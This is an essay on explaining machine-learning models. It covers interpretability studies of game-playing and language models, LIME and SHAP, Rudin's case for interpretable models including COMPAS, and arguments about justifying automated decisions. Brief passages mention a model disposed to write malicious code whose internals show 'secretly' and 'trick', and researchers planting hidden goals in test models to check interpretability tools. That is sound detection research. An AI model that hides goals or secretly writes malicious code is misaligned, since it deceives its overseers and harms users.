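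A probe's results depend on how researchers label what they are looking for. Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong, so the team inferred that the model did not store the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it does store the board in a simple form. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas Li and colleagues had looked for black and white. With the right labels, researchers could control the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven different language models on the game and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

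*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, provides related evidence from Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that people use to play chess. The study found that the engine represents good moves several turns before they would be played, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

Games are favourable cases, though. The moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, so a model that tracks the board can predict the legal moves without error. The pneumonia records, by contrast, lacked information the hospital needed.

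### A two-step question in a language model

Language models are harder to study because each neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, indirectly by training a second network to imitate the layers that process information at each word. This network has 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers could then use this network to graph which features had contributed to which others for a particular prompt.

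One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or derived it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a more direct route also led from Dallas to "Austin".

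The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity fell in the Texas features but stayed about the same in the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

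A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced the answer "Sacramento". The features belong to the replacement model, which may divide up the computation differently from the original. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the original model produced this answer, and that a badly mistaken graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear in that model.

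Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even then, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They include error terms for whatever the replacement model cannot reproduce, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them. The Dallas result therefore shows that a commercial language model can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

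### Words that a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, another team that worked on Anthropic's models published a method that does not need a replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer at the same word and at later ones. For layer ℓ, the lens is the average

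J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at word position t, h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later position t′, and the average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and converting the result into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, gives a ranked list of the words that this activation generally inclines the model to produce. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to a word in a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

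In one example, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five. As it counted, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The team uses the name J-space for the part of the activations that these words pick out, and tested its role by suppressing it. The model then struggled with more complex internal reasoning, but it could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, so the suppression had not just damaged the model in general.

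The researchers also used the J-space to change a model's behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. When the team removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared. In another model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". An engineer could look for such words before relying on a model.

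An empty result would be less informative than a positive one, because the basic lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Outsiders can try the method themselves. *J-Space*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduces a small example on one of those models.

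### Agents that must have a causal model

These experiments show that particular models have learned some structure. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that certain agents must have learned causal structure. Their agent makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and on other variables, which a causal graph connects. The theorem assumes that:

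- the decision affects the reward but none of the other variables that the reward depends on;
- no single decision rule is best in all circumstances;
- the agent chooses optimally under every change in a large set, which includes interventions on individual variables and lotteries between such interventions.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses optimally across a wide range of changes to its environment. They prove that, apart from a negligible set of special cases, an observer could reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects the reward, with its probabilities, from the agent's choices alone. If the agent is only close to optimal, the observer gets an approximate graph.

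A made-up betting game shows how choices can reveal causes. An agent bets on whether a lamp will be on, and wins a pound if it is right. A switch may or may not control the lamp. With probability q, the experimenter forces the lamp off; otherwise she turns the switch on and leaves the lamp alone. If turning on the switch lights the lamp with probability r, the lamp will be on with probability (1 − q)r, so the agent should bet on it only while this is above one half. Suppose the experimenter raises q gradually and the agent changes its bet at q = 0.375. Then 0.625r = 0.5, so r is 0.8. The experimenter has learned from the bets how likely the lamp is to light when somebody turns the switch on, which belongs to the second of Pearl's levels. She could repeat the game with the switch off to find out whether the switch makes any difference.

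The theorem does not show where the causal model is inside an agent or whether anyone could read it. It also assumes the robustness that critics such as Cummings doubt. It supports the critics in one respect, since it implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under at least some of these changes. The pneumonia networks' training, for example, did not reward them for staying accurate after a change in care.

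### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Good predictions on new cases don't guarantee that a model has found the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. In Newton's account, the orbits result from a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

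F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the forces and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula was not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb specific to its task.

Such rules are still structure, and they worked for predicting orbits. But a user who took the accurate orbits as evidence that the model had learned Newtonian mechanics would have been wrong about what else it could do. Astronomers could predict orbits from Kepler's ellipses before anyone knew the law of gravitation, so the model could predict them without learning that law. Also, no planet was pushed off course in the simulations, and Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to agents that cope with such changes.

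The experiment tests what a model can carry over to a new task, not how it computed the orbits. The model could still represent force in a form that the extra training failed to reach, but an engineer would struggle to use such a representation.

### More than one mechanism for the same behaviour

Researchers who find a mechanism may have found only one of several that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. They found that several circuits in a network could reproduce its behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the tests researchers use to match an algorithm to a network's internal states.

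A device that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on can work in at least two ways. It might check whether at least one switch is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both procedures give the right answer in all four cases, but only the first procedure has a step that represents both switches being on. A correct account of how the device reached its output therefore depends on which procedure it uses.

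Modular addition has produced a dispute of this kind. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported that similarly designed networks often use another, the "Pizza". The Pizza adds the two points on the circle as vectors, which gives (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)). In the modulus-7 example, the vector for 3 and 5 points to 205.7 degrees, halfway between their angles, and the rest of the network has to recover the sum from it.

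Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalysed trained networks from that study, treating neurons that share a frequency as a group. In the first layer, the supposed Clock network had almost the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network. The researchers concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that count as Clocks on a different measure. It also found that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores built from the Pizza procedure, and that the reverse also holds. A formula's close fit to a network's scores, such as the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found, therefore can't establish which procedure produced those scores.

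Researchers in this dispute agree that the networks represent numbers as waves and that the right answer gets the highest score, but they disagree about the steps in between. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes these steps as a vote in which each neuron's contribution is biased, but the biases cancel out when the network adds the contributions up.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network needs to have a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and choose among them according to what they want to explain or control. This is a good reply for an engineer who wants to predict the effect of an intervention, because any description that predicts it correctly will do. It is less helpful to a refused applicant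 like Steve. If two equally good descriptions of a network disagreed about whether it had taken his income into account, we could not call either one the explanation of his refusal.

### Descriptions in plain English

A natural language autoencoder is meant to spare researchers much of this work by describing activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld describe it. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short fragments of English. Another copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from the text alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

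Šekrst and Geld object that this score rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. They imagine a description saying that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the part about the words. Replacing the part about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

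Some of the Anthropic team's own results support this objection. The verbalizer invents details, and its rate of invention stayed flat during training. If the score rewarded truth, the rate should have dropped. The team therefore treats the descriptions as hypotheses and checks them by other means. In one check, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written rhyme, calculated how this changed the reconstructed activation, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

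The objection therefore applies to relying on a description alone, not to interventions like this one. Šekrst and Geld would allow descriptions into a safety audit only after some of the descriptions' claims had passed such a test. They add that these tests are hardest to run on commercial models, where people most want them. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in an experimental model and see whether a description reveals it, but they have no record of a commercial model's goals to check a description against.

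### When a mechanism counts as a reason

Any mechanism that passes an intervention test is at least part of the cause of an output. It might also be a representation, in the sense that Williams and colleagues discuss. In philosophy, a representation is a part of a system whose function is to carry information about something else and so guide what the system does. Its vehicle is the physical or numerical pattern, and its content is what the pattern is about. In the Dallas case, the vehicle is a pattern of activation and the content is Texas.

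A mechanism comes closer to a reason when its content explains which output results. A faulty chip could also change a language model's answer, but the fault would not explain why the new answer was "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with California does explain it, because Sacramento is the capital of California. A person can therefore explain the original answer by citing the fact that Dallas is in Texas, without mentioning any numbers inside the model.

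A pocket calculator also represents numbers in this sense, and it has no motives, so such representation is not enough for a motivating reason. Šekrst and Geld discuss a more relevant experiment, in which Anthropic researchers edited a description of a model's state from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and the model's choices changed. The researchers took this as evidence of a belief. But the state could equally have been a record of the task's instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since the edit would have changed the model's choices in those cases too. Attributing a motive to the model therefore requires an argument about what beliefs are, as well as the experiment.

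Normative reasons are easier to separate from the mechanism. The fact that Dallas is in Texas is a reason to answer "Austin" even if the model used the shortcut. Finding the two-step route instead gives a user grounds to expect the answer to change correctly when the question is about another city. In the pneumonia case, a researcher with these tools might have found a pattern in the network that represented asthma and lowered the predicted risk. The researcher might also have been able to remove it, but would still have had to ask the doctors whether to do so.

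## The case for models that can be read directly

Another response to opacity is to avoid building opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, lenders and hospitals should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards with a separate method.

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations, by which she means second, simpler models that imitate the outputs of the first. If an imitation agreed with the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a refused applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people read the calculation itself. Rudin also makes the empirical claim that an interpretable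 model is often about as accurate as a black box, so organisations would usually give up little by using one.

The dilemma has weaknesses. Two models can agree on every case and still calculate differently, as Rudin points out, so a perfect imitation could replace a black box without revealing how it worked. An explanation can also be partial without being wrong. The bank's engineer found that Steve would have got his loan with average debts, and that was exactly true of the formula. Rudin considers such "counterfactual explanations" insufficient, partly because they don't help a judge or loan officer weigh facts that the model never received. That objection is about how much they tell people and doesn't dispute that they are true.

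### Two ways to explain a single prediction

LIME and SHAP are two widely used post-hoc methods. Both require only the ability to run a model on altered inputs, not access to its internals.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a black box that uses only debt and missed payments, and the black box estimates Steve's risk of default at 90%. The explainer runs the black box on Steve's file and on three copies with his debt, his missed payments, or both changed to average figures.

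| Debt | Missed payments | Black box's estimate | Weight in LIME | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve's | Steve's | 0.90 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Steve's | Average | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Average | Steve's | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Average | Average | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model *g* to the black box *f* in the neighbourhood of one case. It chooses *g* to minimise

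Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as a copy gets less like the original. In this example, each replaced figure halves the weight. The best-fitting weighted sum is then 0.07 + 0.50 × debt + 0.30 × missed payments, where each feature counts as 1 if the figure is Steve's and 0 if it is the average. LIME would therefore report that debt added 0.50 to his risk and missed payments added 0.30. The fit is imperfect because missed payments matter more to this black box when debts are high, which a weighted sum cannot express. With a real model, LIME draws many more copies and limits the number of features it reports.

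*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If debt comes first, it raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.50. If it comes second, it raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.90. Debt's SHAP value is the average of 0.30 and 0.60, or 0.45. The value for missed payments is the average of 0.10 and 0.40, or 0.25. Unlike LIME's figures, these values and the starting estimate add up exactly to the prediction (0.20 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.90). Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only way of dividing a prediction into a sum that has this property and two others: missing features get no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a model changes so that the feature contributes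 at least as much as before.

For a weighted sum of independent features, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. Steve's SHAP values under the bank's original formula are 1.5 for debt, 1.2 for missed payments and −0.6 for income, the same figures the engineer could already read.

LIME and SHAP give different explanations of the black box from the same four outputs. If LIME had given all four copies equal weight, it would have assigned 0.45 to debt and 0.25 to missed payments, as SHAP did. The difference comes from the explainer's weights, not from the black box. Rudin would prefer to call such results "summaries of predictions".

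### Naming a variable the model never used

SHAP also requires a decision about how to fill in the features it has not yet added. Suppose half of a town's residents have a previous arrest, and a risk score is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. The score ignores addresses, but 90% of the people with an arrest live in the north of the town and 90% of the others live in the south.

The average score in the town is 0.5, and among northerners it is 0.9. For a northerner with an arrest, learning her address first raises the expected score by 0.4. If her arrest comes first, the expected score rises to 1 and her address adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives her address a value of 0.2 and her arrest 0.3. This is the conditional version of SHAP. The interventional version sets a person's address without changing the expected rate of arrests, so address gets 0 and arrest gets 0.5. *Manifold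 Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that the conditional version can mislead.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use but which is correlated with features it did. Interventional SHAP gave it none.

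Chen and colleagues nevertheless think both versions have a use. In a test with loan data, they replaced the features that each version ranked highest for an applicant with average values. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster, so that version would suit someone like Steve who wants to know what the bank's model responds to. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking identified more of those genes. It can also reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive variable that its designers left out. Researchers still disagree about which version to use, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

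### COMPAS and a three-rule rival

The dispute over COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, involved a similar problem. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race had a large effect in this model even after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica said that COMPAS was racially biased.

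Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated ProPublica's analysis and also found a large effect of race, but disputed its conclusion. ProPublica's model assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. In their partial reconstruction, the raw score falls by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. Age and race are correlated in these data, so errors from fitting age with a straight line can look like an effect of race. After subtracting their age curve, they predicted the rest of the score from age and criminal history, with and without race. Their most accurate method had an average error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

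Their reconstruction is also a post-hoc account of a black box, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify it. They lacked many of the questionnaire answers used in the score, including some about work and money that may be stand-ins for race. A score that ignored race would not necessarily be fair either, since the company and ProPublica defined fairness differently. Publishing the formula would have settled the narrower question of whether it included race.

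Rudin's proposed alternative is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County data:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

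CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of the share of training cases misclassified and a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The algorithm found the best possible list for these data in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions in Broward County. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, any of which could be mistyped. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

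This comparison is good evidence that a court doesn't need a secret score to predict arrests this well. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS was designed by experts rather than by machine learning. Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which won a prize and, she reports, performed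 as well as the black boxes.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. Many models that make different predictions can often fit a limited set of records with about the same accuracy. She calls this collection a Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This makes a readable model likely for many tasks, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular task.

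Recent comparisons on tabular data (records in rows and columns) mostly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six kinds of model on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate readable curve for each input, had the best average rank, just ahead of two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with an average AUC of 0.909 against 0.908. Two interpretable models that were more compact scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the leaders on average, so the models that are easiest to read may still be somewhat less accurate.

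Other studies also found that interpretable models can be about as accurate as black-box models, with some exceptions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports that interpretable models built by the FastSRS algorithm were about as accurate as two black-box methods. In *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network matched XGBoost's accuracy on some datasets and was slightly less accurate on others. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which decision trees and rules were somewhat less accurate than opaque combinations of models.

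Choosing a readable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets. For tasks that sort cases into classes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which methods would do well. Methods that explicitly search for very simple models took much longer to train.

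### Images and text

The tabular evidence doesn't carry over to images and text. A short rule about pixels would be useless because a single pixel, unlike a column labelled "previous offences", means nothing by itself. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow even a weighted sum if hundreds or thousands of words contribute to it.

For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to stored examples and add up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. The network calculates its answer from these matches, so they are not post-hoc explanations. However, a neural network still computes the similarities, so a user can see which throat was matched but not why the two scored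 as similar.

Rudin's policy proposals allow for such cases. The stronger one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Neither would forbid a network for reading X-rays if no interpretable model could match its accuracy.

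### What post-hoc explanations are good for

An imperfect explanation can still expose a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Rudin concedes that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that another network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

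Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) gives a more general defence. It accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's workings, but argues that they can benefit doctors in three ways. They can help doctors predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. They can also help doctors decide when to overrule the model; in one experiment the paper cites, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the regions that had influenced its output. Finally, together with information about the model's reliability and design, they can give doctors evidence to justify their own decisions.

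Hatherley and colleagues also report evidence on the other side. Researchers have obtained reassuring explanations for networks that had not been trained at all, and in some experiments teams did worse with explanations than without them. Highlighting can also be uninformative. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, and that hospitals can reduce the risk, for instance by requiring doctors to record their own judgement first.

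The radiology result shows that an explanation can be useful without being fully faithful, which is consistent with Rudin's dilemma. But the result is an average over many scans, and a patient who asks why the system flagged her scan needs an explanation that is right about that scan. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would keep explanation tools for tasks such as debugging. They would have experts check a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations to create trust.

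### Why a readable rule may still be a bad reason

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an output would not show that the output was good. Anyone can see that the CORELS list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. The algorithm included that rule because it reduced errors on the Broward County records by more than the penalty for adding a rule. If the police there were quicker to arrest young men than other people for the same conduct, the records could support the same rule. The rule also doesn't show what would happen if a court detained or released such a man. Rudin and Carlson (2019) claim in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, but they also warn that prediction is different from causal inference.

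The Rashomon argument adds to the difficulty, because many models may fit the records about equally well and an algorithm returns only one of them. Rudin accepts that a small change to the data or the algorithm could produce a completely different model. A decision tree in Rudin and Carlson's tutorial also predicts arrest within two years, but it uses a person's juvenile record and not their sex. A 19-year-old man who learned that the rule list had counted his sex against him could reasonably ask why the court had not used the tree.

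He could ask this only because the list is readable. A judge could also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know that.

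## The case that justification matters more than explanation

The 19-year-old man could read the whole rule list and still want a normative reason, that is, a reason why a court should use it. Babic and colleagues think people affected by automated decisions mostly need normative reasons, and that an institution can often give them without knowing what went on inside the model. They favour interpretable models where available, but doubt that developers will give up large models for simpler ones, or that a simple enough model always exists for images and text.

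They argue that understanding a model is neither enough to make it trustworthy nor necessary for trusting it. They imagine a simple, open algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants on accepted grounds, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding is not enough. The example shows that an open procedure can be unfair, but it also supports openness, because patients would want to know about the rule, and in a black box it might have gone unnoticed for years.

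### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument that understanding is unnecessary comes from medicine. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades, though researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. People trust such drugs because of trials, long experience, and some confidence in the regulators who approve them.

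Doctors have also been wrong when they had an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials showed that this theory was false. Many researchers expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop cancer and to die than those who didn't.

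Unlike a drug trial, however, the usual test of a model does not involve an intervention. The pneumonia networks' accuracy on old records showed only that they worked under existing care. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors followed the model's advice with patients whose doctors did not. In the invented hospital, such a trial would have exposed the danger of sending asthmatics home without anyone looking inside the model. But the doctors in the original project recognised the same danger as soon as they read the asthma rule, without any patient dying.

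### Reliability as a ground for belief

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a similar view of medical AI. It applies computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek developed earlier for computer simulations. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The paper's example is dose-AI, an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even if they can't follow the calculations.

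A reliable system has to be more than lucky. Suppose a bad system gets half its doses right. It has about a 3% chance of getting five in a row right, and after such a run its chance of getting the sixth right is still only 50%. Durán and Jongsma therefore adopt four signs of reliability from the earlier work:

- Developers have compared the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data.
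- They have checked that its results don't depend on some artificial feature of the model.
- The methods behind it have a record of successes and failures in use.
- Experts in the field have evaluated it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace these checks. A hospital could use a second algorithm to explain dose-AI, but it would then need a reason to believe that explanation was correct. This is a good objection to tools such as LIME and SHAP, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's rule lists, which people can read without a second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma also waver on transparency. They say that the theory does not require it, but later add it to the signs of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient".

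A reliable prediction is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first, but they disagree about which risk is worse.

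### Tom's place in the kidney queue

In one example, an automated system places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney, and he asks why. The hospital could use LIME or SHAP to tell him which features counted against him. Babic and colleagues argue that this would give him neither a motivating reason (why the decision was made) nor a normative reason (what would justify it). The tools are meant to supply a motivating reason, but they produce the coefficients of a second model fitted afterwards. Those coefficients are not good normative reasons either, because the fitting procedure is designed to match the output and doesn't reliably pick out morally relevant facts.

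The first half of this argument is too sweeping. Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as causes, and changing a model's inputs can reveal causes, as it did for Steve's refusal. Their complaint is fair when the second model fits badly or when someone presents its coefficients as the black box's own reasoning.

Babic and colleagues think the hospital owes Tom a moral argument for his position in the queue, rather than such coefficients. The argument would depend on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good-quality life he would gain compared with other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race and religion, whatever the consequences. They test this view on an extreme case, a queue of fifty White patients in their fifties who are in poor health and fifty Black patients in their twenties who are in good health.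 The system gives the White patients the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking.

They consider whether a lottery could justify Tom's place. They think random allocation might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not for kidneys in ordinary circumstances. A fair lottery would put all fifty White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom would have excellent reason to doubt that there had been one. And a lottery could justify his place only if it had happened. When an institution defends an outcome by pointing to a fair process, it is claiming that the process produced the outcome, so at least some justifications need a causal account.

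In another of their examples, justifying a decision requires a different kind of causal information. A hospital in a flu outbreak decides to treat the sickest patients, then discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may still be justified if the White patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses many sick Black patients. The hospital can find out by comparing the measure with the patients' actual condition, without examining the inner workings of any model.

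Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications because they doubt that a machine can derive values from facts or from surveys of majority opinion. They would not expect one for every trade a financial algorithm makes, but a person affected by a decision about medical care or other scarce resources might have a right to one. A written justification gives others something to challenge and can show respect for the person refused. It can also keep people quiet, which they concede would be a bad reason for having it.

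### The comparison with appeal courts

The legal model for this proposal is the appeal court. An American appeal court typically accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for errors of law. An appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but she sets the suspicion aside and reviews the reasons in the written opinion. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for evidence of a bribe. They conclude that what matters is whether the decision is justified, since its real causes may be hidden even from the judge who made it.

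In the census case that Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss, the Supreme Court cared which reasons the Secretary had acted on. Evidently, both the justification for a decision and the actual reasons behind it can matter in law, depending on the setting.

A trial judge commits herself to her reasons when she issues her opinion, whereas a black box gives only a result and somebody else writes the reasons afterward. Steve's file contains reasons both to lend and to refuse, so a bank employee could write a respectable defense of either output. That defense means little unless the bank has said beforehand how it weighs debt against income and applies the same weighting to everyone. Babic and colleagues see part of this problem when they object to a hospital that switches halfway through from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest, even if its final figures look balanced.

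Babic and colleagues' comparison with children is less successful. A parent who asks a child to explain throwing a rock at a window wants to know why the child thought this was acceptable, not how the child's arm moved. Babic and colleagues take that as a request for normative reasons, but the parent is asking what the child was thinking. If an older sister came up with an excellent reason afterwards, it would not answer the parent's question.

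### Explaining the decision or the decider

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. Robbins expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. In his view, requiring all AI to be explainable would exclude useful systems whose outputs need no explanation. One such system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

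Robbins says this system cannot cause harm, because an operator working without it would have missed the same cases. That is doubtful, since an operator who relies on the system may listen less carefully, and a false alarm could take an ambulance away from someone else. The figures are still a good reason to use the system.

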